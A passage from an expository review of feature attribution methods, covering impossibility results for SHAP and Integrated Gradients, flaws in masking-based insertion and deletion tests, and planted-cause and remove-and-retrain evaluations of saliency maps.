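| Flat | −ReLU(t − 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the feature a score of 1 in all three models. But slightly increasing the feature raises the output of the rising model, lowers the output of the falling model, and doesn't change the output of the flat one. Knowing the prediction and the baseline output wouldn't help the user tell the models apart, since those are also the same for all three.

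Any test of whether the output rises or falls near 0 uses only the score, so it must treat the rising and falling models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability q when the score is 1, it is right about the rising model with probability q and about the falling model with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, so the test's worst-case probabilities of being right about rising and falling models add up to at most 1. Replacing the falling model with the flat one proves the same for the question about the watermark.

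Relying only on certain scores, such as very large ones or zeros, doesn't help, as the model t − c · ReLU(t − 1) shows. Its slope near 0 is 1 for every c, but its output at the baseline is 2 − c, so its score is c − 2. If c is 2, the score is 0, and an engineer who concluded that the network ignores the feature would be wrong. If c is 102, the score is 100. Changing the slope beyond t = 1 can give the falling and flat models any score too. When the baseline is a distribution, we can get any score by adjusting the outputs outside the neighbourhood until they have the required average.

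Linearity extends the argument to many features. In the form Bilodeau and colleagues use, it means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. (This follows from the linearity and dummy properties discussed earlier.) So we can add the same functions of other features to the rising model and to the falling model, and the two will still have identical attributions for every feature. Looking at the other features' scores therefore doesn't help, because whenever a test is right about one model, it is wrong about another that is equally simple.

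### The question a gradient can answer

At t = 0 the rising, falling and flat models have gradients of 1, −1 and 0, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is enough to answer the user's question perfectly if the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the three models differ however close to 0 we look. Integrated Gradients captures large changes that a gradient misses, but loses information about small ones.

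How small the neighbourhood must be depends on where the model's linear region ends, which the gradient doesn't show. If the user chooses the neighbourhood before seeing the model, the gradient can fail too.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set a stricter requirement, that an explanation reveal something about the model's outputs at other inputs. Suppose a user knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction for x rules out some of these functions, and the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the set of remaining functions is less complex than the set that remained before the user saw the explanation. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

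By this standard, the gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general. Anyone can bend such a function in a tiny region around x to give it the required gradient, without changing its output at any other data point. This is true even of functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, because they can have steep ripples. Limiting the size of the gradients isn't enough to make the gradient informative, but also limiting how fast they can change is.

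Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it draws on a much larger part of the input space. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and gives the same output to every input that ends up in the same place, called a leaf. When features are continuous, the SHAP scores at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A deep enough tree can put every other data point in a leaf so small that it contains no such inputs. The tree's outputs at those points can then be anything, whatever the SHAP scores at x are. SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited.

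The result also covers sums of deep trees that each use a single feature. This is surprising because SHAP is exactly right for such models, where each feature's score is its tree's output at x minus that tree's average output. So a SHAP score can be correct for one applicant without giving any information about the next.

### Models that nobody designed to mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that SHAP can also fail on real models, not just on artificial examples like the rising model. First, they calculated that the scores have the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for simple polynomial models.

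A quadratic shows how numbers like these can arise. Let f(t) = at + bt², where a and b are independent random numbers from the same distribution, equally likely to be positive or negative. Let the baseline be a distribution with an average of 0. At t = 0, the slope is a and the score is −b times the average of t² over the baseline. The score doesn't depend on a, so its sign differs from the slope's half the time. At t = ½, if the average of t² over the baseline is ¼, the slope is a + b and the score is a/2. These have opposite signs only if b has the opposite sign to a and is larger in size, which happens a quarter of the time.

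The range from 25% to 50% depends on the baseline averaging zero. For the same quadratic at t = 0 with a single baseline of −0.1, the score is 0.1a − 0.01b. If a and b are normally distributed, its sign is wrong only about 3% of the time. With a baseline of 0.1 the sign is nearly always wrong, although a user could correct for this by remembering that the input is below the baseline. Errors can therefore be common in ordinary functions, but these figures don't measure how common they are in practice.

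The second kind of evidence comes from trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, including measurements of wine quality and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They computed attributions for various features, then checked how each network's output changed when the feature changed. One task was to tell whether the output rose or fell, which a loan applicant would want to know. The other was to tell whether it changed at all, which would matter to someone checking whether a network relies on a watermark.

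Bilodeau and colleagues plotted ROC curves, which show how many true cases a test detects against how many false alarms it produces as the threshold on the score varies. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay close to it. Accuracy alone could have hidden this failure, because if the output rises in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rising" is right 80% of the time. They found that the tests were no more accurate than guessing on the same unbalanced data.

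The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because their scores need not add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. This doesn't make them reliable, and their results were mixed.

The experiments show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on networks that nobody built as counterexamples. But they tested only whether scores show how the output responds to changes near the actual input, so they don't establish that SHAP is no better than guessing in general. A score that fails this test could still be a good guide to what happens when the feature takes its baseline value.

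### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case over a large class of models, so a user who knows more about the model can infer more from the scores. For a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and the baseline gives the exact slope. In the example with a value of 0, a baseline of 2 and a score of 1, the average slope between the two points is −½. If the user knows that the output moves in only one direction, it must be falling or flat near 0, which rules out the rising model. If the user knows that the slope changes by less than ½ per unit, the slope at 0 must be strictly negative. No such limit applies to ReLU networks in general, because their slopes can change abruptly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau similarly read the theorem as a result about what nobody can conclude when the assumptions about the model are too general.

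The theorem also applies only to conclusions drawn from the scores. Moving the baseline from 2 to 0.5 would give the rising model a score of −0.5 and the falling model a score of 0.5, which would distinguish them. With one feature, a score is the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The one-dimensional case is therefore almost obvious, because a function's output at 2 doesn't determine its slope at 0. It is less obvious that SHAP's averaging over every subset of the features doesn't fix the problem.

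Finally, whether the scores are reliable depends on the question. A score of 1 correctly shows that each of the three models outputs 1 more at 0 than at 2. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, the scores correctly give the effect of replacing any one feature with its baseline value. If features interact, the scores can get this effect wrong too, as they do for OR and AND. Shapley values also have guarantees for some statistical questions. *SHAP-XRT*, by Teneggi and colleagues, connects them to tests of a particular kind of conditional independence and shows when they support valid claims about a feature's importance.

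Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the summation property and linearity together don't let a user infer how a model behaves near an input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly describes this as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Caraker and colleagues' own theorem is about a different problem, which is that retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the importance ranking of two strongly correlated features. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the data from one model's scores, but as they acknowledge, SHAP may have computed the correct Shapley values for every one of those models.

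### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also propose an alternative, which is to decide on a question and then run the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters near x, a user can try random values of it within the neighbourhood and see whether the output changes. If the output really is constant, this test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on how easily the random values could miss a change. A narrow enough spike could escape any number of them, so the guarantee requires a limit L on how much the output can change per unit of the feature. For variation at a scale of ε, the sensitivity after n evaluations is

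1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, ten evaluations have a 65% chance of detecting the variation, and fifty have a 99.5% chance. The user needs a rough estimate of L, which is rarely known for a deep network.

The number of evaluations needed grows quickly when several features can vary at once. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten features, their formula gives a sensitivity of about 88% for about 20,000 evaluations. These numbers are consistent with each feature's random value having a 40% chance of landing close enough to the peak of the variation. The chance that all ten values do so is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, so at least one of 20,000 attempts will probably succeed.

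Even that figure is optimistic if the peak is in a corner of the region that the user samples, because half of each feature's useful range then lies outside the region. The chance per feature falls to 20%, the chance for all ten falls to about one in ten million, and 20,000 evaluations would find the peak only about 0.2% of the time. But an exact SHAP calculation with 20 baseline inputs takes about as many evaluations as the direct approach, because ten features have 1,024 subsets.

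Direct querying therefore works well for specific questions about a few features. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark, for example, can treat the whole mark as one feature and test it. Direct querying can't replace a saliency map for a user who wants to know which of 150,528 numbers matter, because random sampling can't cover so many dimensions. But the theorem suggests that a saliency map from SHAP or Integrated Gradients may not answer that question reliably either.

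Another approach is to add information about where the explanation holds. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative about functions with bounded gradients if it comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of x. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, turn this idea into an explanation card, a document for the people affected by a decision. In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutsche Marks. The card adds that saving more will also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a new job might change the result.

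Günther and colleagues also design a card for SHAP. It shows several SHAP explanations to indicate how stable they are, and it says whether the scores connect to the prediction, which they can do only if the model has no strong interactions. This information has to come from examining the model, so the cards are consistent with the theorem. They also move the work of examining the model from the applicant, who usually can't query it, to the bank, which can.

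### Related theorems on recourse, linear regions and local fits

Other impossibility results sound similar but rule out different things. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. Providing recourse means that the scores show a user who wants to change a decision a direction that would give a good enough result, whenever one is within reach. Robustness means that the scores vary continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

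The proof idea works for f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Only an increase works when x is above 0.75, so the score must be positive there, and only a decrease works when x is below −0.75, so the score must be negative there. A continuous score must therefore equal 0 somewhere between those values, where it indicates neither direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad's score for this function is 2x, so it fails at x = 0.

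Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a program that checks profile pictures. The program squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too small. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel a score of 0, although darkening the background enough would have made the program accept it.

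This theorem covers more methods than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues because it doesn't require the summation property or linearity, but it is also easier to avoid. A method that doesn't have to be continuous can always provide recourse by pointing to the nearest input with a good enough result. Fokkema and colleagues recommend choosing recourse over continuity if the two conflict, and suggest that a method could also list several directions instead of choosing one. Giving up continuity seems a small loss, because correct scores can jump, as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) does when x₁ overtakes x₂. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would still be subject to the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which doesn't assume continuity.

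In their 2019 paper on full-gradient representation, Srinivas and Fleuret proved a different conflict, between local and global importance. Their local requirement, called weak dependence, is that the scores stay the same throughout a linear region. Integrated Gradients doesn't meet this requirement. With a baseline of zero, it gives the function 3x₁ − 2x₂ scores of 3 and −2 at (1, 1), but 6 and −2 at (2, 1), although the slopes are the same. This conflict arises even for a linear function, whose slopes a user can work out from either set of scores if they know it is linear. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns models for which users can't work out the slopes from the scores.

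As Günther and colleagues note, Han and colleagues showed in 2022 that many attribution methods can be understood as fitting a simple function to the model near an input. The result depends on which nearby inputs the method uses, because a function that fits well in one neighbourhood can fit badly in another. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares to the rising, falling and flat models between 0 and 1 gives the correct slopes of 1, −1 and 0, but fitting it between 0 and 2 gives a slope of −½ for all three. LIME would therefore distinguish these models if its altered copies stayed close to the input, but not if they were spread evenly up to 2.

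## Whether masking tests prove that a region caused the prediction

Researchers who propose a new saliency map usually test it by keeping the pixels with the highest scores, painting the rest of the image grey, and checking whether the network still gives the same label. If a photograph reduced to a dog's face still gets the label "dog", the map seems to have identified the cause of the original prediction.

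Any fixed number of pixels to keep would be arbitrary, so the insertion test uses many. It starts from a blank image, restores the pixels from highest attribution score to lowest, and records the label's probability at each step. The insertion score is the average of these probabilities, and higher is better. The deletion test removes pixels from the original image in the same order. A lower average is better in this test, because the probability should fall quickly once the important pixels are gone. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which uses saliency maps to train models that reason about images, takes good scores on the two tests to mean that the highlighted regions have "a stronger causal effect" on the model's responses.

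### From a label to a cause

The argument for that reading has five steps:

1. The network labels the full photograph "dog".
2. It also answers "dog" when it sees only the face, surrounded by grey.
3. The grey contributes nothing to the second answer, so the face alone produced it.
4. The face has the same effect in the full photograph as in the masked one.
5. Therefore, the face caused the label of the full photograph.

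The test establishes steps 1 and 2, but steps 3 and 4 are assumptions. The value used to fill the masked pixels can affect the result. Suppose a network detects edges by reading two neighbouring pixels and outputting |x₁ − x₂|. If both pixels are white (1), the output is 0, because there is no edge. If we keep x₁ and replace x₂ with black (0), the output becomes 1. The test would suggest that x₁ is enough for the network to detect an edge, but the only edge is the one the black fill created next to x₁.

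### Masks for labels the network rejected

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, found similar failures in trained image classifiers. They searched for masks that would make a network give a chosen label, including labels it had firmly rejected. Two of their examples come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

| | Photograph of a ship | Photograph of a bird |
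| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the right label, full image | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Insertion score of the mask for the right label | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Wrong label | cat | frog |
| Probability of the wrong label, full image | at most 0.00001 | at most 0.00001 |
| Insertion score of the mask for the wrong label | 0.18 | 0.71 |

To average 0.71, the probability of "frog" must have been above 0.5 for at least two fifths of the mask sizes. If the first mask proves that some pixels made the network answer "bird", then the second proves that some pixels made it answer "frog", even though it didn't answer "frog" for the original image.

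Gupta and colleagues explain that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a new network to guess the class of CIFAR-10 photographs from the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. This shows that the masks contain a lot of information about the class, but not that an ordinary network, which never trained on masks, would use it.

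A mask can also support a wrong label without its shape contributing anything. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, of which 600 each add 1 to the total and 400 each subtract 1. The total is 200, so the classifier answers "yes". If we keep 200 of the negative features and set the rest to zero, the total is −200 and the answer is "no". The zeros add nothing to the total, so the "no" comes from real evidence that the other features outweighed in the full input. An insertion score for "frog" doesn't show whether the mask's shape created something froglike or the mask kept the few froglike parts of the bird.

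### Borrowing two standards from logic

Gupta and colleagues treat a mask as a proof that the network gives image x the label a. In logic, a proof system should be complete, meaning that it can prove every true statement, and sound, meaning that it cannot prove false ones. The usual insertion test checks only for completeness.

Let f be the probability that the network gives label a on the full image, and let g be the insertion score of the map that a method produces for that label. The method is α-complete if g ≥ α · f, and β-sound if g ≤ f/β. Its scores for one label are

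completeness = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f, 1 }

soundness = min{ max(f, ε₂) / g, 1 }

Both are best at 1. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ keep labels with negligible probabilities from dominating the result. The method's score for each image is its worst over all the labels, and these scores are averaged over the images. This soundness, called logical soundness below, concerns which labels a method can support, not whether a causal claim about the network is true.

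One of their examples is a photograph to which the network gives the label "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They compare their own method, at two strengths of a penalty that makes masks smoother, with an earlier method by Phang and colleagues:

| | Strong smoothing | Weak smoothing | Phang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion score for "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
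| Insertion score for "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| Worst completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Worst soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

With strong smoothing, the completeness for "desk" is 0.65/0.67, or 0.97. With weak smoothing, both insertion scores are higher, so the usual test would prefer those masks. But the mask for "desktop computer" scores 0.29, more than twice the probability that the network gave that label, and the soundness is only about 0.13/0.29. (The table's figures seem to come from unrounded probabilities, so they differ slightly from what the rounded ones give.)

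### How the methods scored

The method that Gupta and colleagues propose searches for a small mask that keeps a label's probability high when pixels from a random training image fill the rest of the picture. That is harder than keeping it high against plain grey. They tested it on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Map | Insertion | Logical completeness | Logical soundness |
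| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same, with weaker smoothing | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| A blob in the centre of every image | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The map with the best insertion score is less sound than random scores. Random scores are fairly sound only because they support hardly any label, so a method needs to do well on both measures.

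The blob's score is the most damaging result for the insertion test. The blob does not depend on the network or the image, yet it matches the main method's score of 0.74. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because photographers place objects in the centre. When they repeated the test on corners cut from the photographs, the blob's score fell to 0.62. But their main method also fell, from 0.74 to 0.64, and random scores fell from 0.45 to 0.35, so centring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The deletion test, where lower is better, did no better as a test, since random scores got 0.45 and their main method got 0.50.

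Logical soundness also has weaknesses. The method by Phang and colleagues makes one mask, for the network's top label, and returns it for every label. It never searches for a mask that supports an unlikely label, so it automatically gets a good soundness score. When Gupta and colleagues changed their own method to return one mask for every label, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall.

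The soundness score can also penalise a correct finding. Some of the paper's photographs contain both elephants and zebras, and its method finds a sensible mask for each animal, although the network is confident of only one label. If the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.01, a convincing zebra mask will lower the soundness score. But the network may well have responded to the zebra, and softmax may have given it a low probability only because the elephant's logit was higher. The paper leaves images with several correct labels as an open question, and it recommends both measures as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to use.

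### Why smoothness helps

The smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring values in the mask, so a scattered mask gets a larger penalty than a compact one. Researchers had used it because it makes maps look more natural. Gupta and colleagues found that it can also improve logical soundness, which is a better reason to use it. For an 18-layer network on ImageNet, the penalty raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.70 but lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.76.

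The linear classifier with 1,000 features shows why. Someone who may keep any 200 features can get a total of 200 or −200 and so support either answer. If we instead shuffle the features and allow only unbroken stretches of 200, each stretch is a random sample, so its total averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 12. The total will rarely be negative, so the wrong answer becomes hard to support. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that if the stretches are long enough, then with high probability at least one supports the classifier's answer and none supports the opposite. The required length grows with log(d)/γ², where d is the number of features and γ measures how decisive the classifier's prediction is.

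A smoothness penalty leaves less room for cherry-picking, but it doesn't make a mask a better record of what the network used. If the network relies on scattered pixels, the penalty would hide them.

### Another measure called soundness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, use the same two words for something else. They start from the set of features that the network uses, which they call predictive, and define

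soundness = attribution on predictive features / total attribution

completeness = predictive information in the attributed features / predictive information in all features

If a map assigns 8 of its 10 points to parts of a dog that the network uses and the other 2 to sky that it doesn't use, its soundness is 0.8. This calculation doesn't involve a rival label, so a map for "bird" could be perfectly sound in this sense even if the same method also produced a convincing map for "frog".

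The definition is closer to the question of whether an attribution is true. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls an attribution method sound only if it gives the true causes of a prediction. The definition also uses the sizes of the scores, which insertion and deletion ignore. Li and colleagues compare two maps that score three features 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1.1, 100. Both maps put the features in the same order, so they get identical insertion and deletion scores, although only the second makes the third feature overwhelmingly important.

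Nobody knows which features are predictive, so Li and colleagues add features in batches, starting with the highest scores, and treat a batch as unpredictive if it barely improves the network's accuracy. This means testing the network on masked images again. They must also assume that if a network does worse on one set of features than on another, the first set contains less predictive information.

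That assumption can fail even for a linear classifier. Suppose three features contribute 1, −2 and 3, and a positive total gives the right answer. The first feature alone gives the right answer, but adding the second brings the total to −1, which is wrong, even though adding a feature cannot remove information. Li and colleagues apply the assumption to accuracy over a whole dataset, where such cases may partly cancel out, and conjecture that it holds for fully trained networks. Redundancy is also a problem. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the right label, the procedure could count the second ear it adds as unpredictive. Li and colleagues reduce this bias by adding features in batches and stopping before the accuracy levels off.

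### Images unlike the training data

Networks rarely train on photographs that are mostly grey, so a masking test may measure how a network copes with strange images. Gupta and colleagues say that trained networks generally continue to work on masked images. A study of breast scans gives more cause for concern. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a transformer, a type of network that divides each image into patches, and removed the patches in four ways:

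| What replaces a deleted patch | Random map | Best of six methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, darker than anything in the test scans | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| White, brighter than anything in the test scans | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| The darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Nothing: the network skips the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), so the test barely distinguished them from a random map. This is probably because such extreme values disrupt the network wherever they appear. The choice of replacement also changed which method ranked first. Poolpol and colleagues prefer to have the network skip the patch, which transformers allow. Their network was right on only 57% of test scans, and they don't know whether the methods would rank the same way on stronger networks.

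For other networks, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when the fill was a fixed colour (a correlation of 0.01), but the blended fill raised the correlation to 0.54.

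Even so, no fill is neutral, because filling a masked region by blending in its surroundings can partly restore what the test was meant to remove, and a more realistic fill might add new evidence. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore reports results for two fills. Comparing them shows how much a ranking depends on the fill, but not which ranking is right.

### Three criteria, three winners

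Different masking tests can disagree even if nothing is wrong with the fill. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight criteria, which they sort into three groups:

- **Correspondence:** the scores should predict or track changes in the output. This group contains infidelity and faithfulness correlation.
- **Dependence:** disturbing the highlighted features should change the output. This group contains comprehensiveness, the area over the perturbation curve (a relative of the deletion test), and the prediction gap on important features.
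- **Retained support:** the highlighted features should keep the output high, or disturbing the others should not matter. This group contains sufficiency, the insertion score, and the prediction gap on unimportant features.

In one constructed example, a model has four features, all switched on, and outputs 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the drop in output when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two highest-scored features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

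| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does better on one of the tests. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves an output of 1, because their effect depends on the other features. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's output, so the split result isn't due to erratic behavior in the model.

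Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no criterion is correct in general. An evaluator should first decide what the explanation claims, then which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and then how to combine the results. The explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose can help justify these choices.

American lenders must send rejected applicants a notice stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds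 by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. When two factors are present and either is enough for a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how lenders should treat such interactions.

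### From the masked image back to the original

An insertion test can show that a region is enough to produce the label when a particular fill surrounds it, and a deletion test can show that replacing the region with a particular fill removes the label. Both are causal claims about the network. The deletion result also concerns the original prediction, because it compares the full image with a specified alternative. Neither test shows that the network used the region in the same way when it processed the whole image.

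An input can pass a masking test even if the original prediction didn't come through it. In the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), when both inputs are 1, the output of 1 comes from the first unit, which depends only on x₁. If we keep x₂ and set x₁ to 0, the output is still 1, but it now comes from the second unit. So x₂ passes the test through a unit that was inactive in the original computation. None of the eight criteria could detect this, because they all depend only on the network's outputs.

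Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that a high insertion score does not prove that a region caused a real image network's prediction. Their method, which directly optimises the insertion score, scored 0.729 and 0.849 on two networks on ImageNet, while the best established methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. But the optimiser could also make a network assign a requested label to an entirely black picture, in at least 92.8% of attempts on every network they tried. Its deletion scores on ImageNet were the worst in the comparison, so running both tests would have raised suspicion.

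For each image, they also found a set of internal channels whose removal cut the original label's probability by more than half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off. Maps from the established methods kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion scores, but the optimised maps kept 79% on one network and 82% on the other. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The optimised maps had evidently produced the label largely through channels other than those the network relied on for the original image.

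*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) also distinguishes the masked prediction from the unmasked one, but checks the unmasked one with insertion and deletion curves. These curves can't establish what caused the unmasked prediction, because nearly every point on them is the output for another altered image. Switching off channels is more informative but also has limits. When Zhang and McMillan hid patches instead of channels in a transformer, the optimised maps kept 45% of their score and an established method kept 47%. Every masked image changes a network's internal activity to some extent, and they set no threshold for when the change is too large for a map to explain the original prediction.

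## Experiments in which the true cause is known

Masking tests compare a saliency map with a network's answers to altered images, because researchers usually don't know which pixels the network used. They can't learn this from human judgement either. In ERASER, a benchmark for text, people marked the words that justify each label, and Sarpong and Commey report that attribution methods that do well on automatic tests often miss those words. This could be because the methods failed or because the networks relied on other words.

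To test attributions against a known cause, researchers usually alter the training data so that a chosen feature predicts the label, train a network on the data, and check whether attributions point to that feature. But the network doesn't have to use that feature. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier benchmark that put dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label. Its creators took the background to be the true cause. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures was accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone, so an attribution map that marked the animal might have been right.

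In 2022, Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol for text that guards against this. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the researcher inserts a known shortcut, verifies that the trained model uses it, and only then checks how high the attribution methods rank it. Most planted-cause experiments are weakest at the verification step.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is an older approach that does not involve planting a cause. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to address the problem that networks may fail on masked photographs simply because they have never seen any. ROAR masks the training and test images according to an attribution, trains a new network on them, and measures its accuracy. Several attribution methods, including the gradient, did no better than random scores.

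That summary of the results comes from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, who in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* proposed a variant called DiffROAR. They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient and train two new networks, one on the highest-ranked pixels and one on the lowest-ranked:

DiffROAR = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

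Random scores give a value of about zero. A negative value means pixels with small gradients were more useful than pixels with large gradients.

DiffROAR was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, and close to zero on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. It was negative for two deeper networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, whenever k was below about 40%. Scores were much higher after adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause as many mistakes as possible. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

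DiffROAR measures which pixels are informative enough to train a new network, which may not be the pixels that the old network used. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the old network relies on one feature and the new one reaches the same accuracy with another, retraining makes the first feature look unimportant. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes that both networks learn the same features, and that it can't rank features in data where every feature carries the same information.

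The masks are also a problem, because a network trained on masked images can learn their shapes. Rong and colleagues could predict the class of most CIFAR-10 photographs from the shape of a mask alone. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but noise leaves the outline of the mask visible. The negative scores therefore show that pixels with large gradients were poor data for training a classifier, but showing that the gradients misdescribed the original network would take a further argument.

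### A digit and a decoy

Shah and colleagues were aware of this weakness, so they also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image and so carries no information about the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

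Networks trained on these images were right 99.99% of the time. In ordinary networks, gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, masking and two other methods all highlighted both blocks. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the ordinary networks used the null block by setting every pixel in it to zero. The label stayed the same for almost every image, so the block was not necessary for the label. But a score can change without changing the label, and masking can mark the null block only if covering part of it changes the output. The null block probably did affect these networks' scores a little.

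A second version of the dataset, in which the digit was always at the top, helps to explain why. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it marked only the top block. These networks were right every time when the digit was at the top, but only about 55% of the time when it was at the bottom, so they had evidently learned to ignore the lower half. A network trained on the original dataset can't ignore either half, because the digit may appear in either. Something slightly digit-like in the null block would count as evidence, and a gradient measures the effect of this kind of hypothetical change.

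Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage: the gradient for one image marks places where other images have their evidence. They also prove that it can happen in a simplified setting. In the simplest case, an input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are 0. The following classifier is always right:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

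Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the other five, wherever the evidence is. The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. At least one of those that separate the two labels by the widest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in every position that could hold the evidence and zero in the positions that never do. Earlier work had shown that if the training of such networks converges, it converges to a network with the widest margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the network with leaking gradients, but in an experiment, the gradients of networks with 10,000 hidden units did leak.

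These gradients are correct, since raising x₁ slightly does raise f even if x₃ holds the evidence. The theorem refutes the assumption that a large gradient marks evidence in the image at hand. For this classifier, gradient times input would give the whole score to the only nonzero number. That fix doesn't work on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines and Integrated Gradients marked it too.

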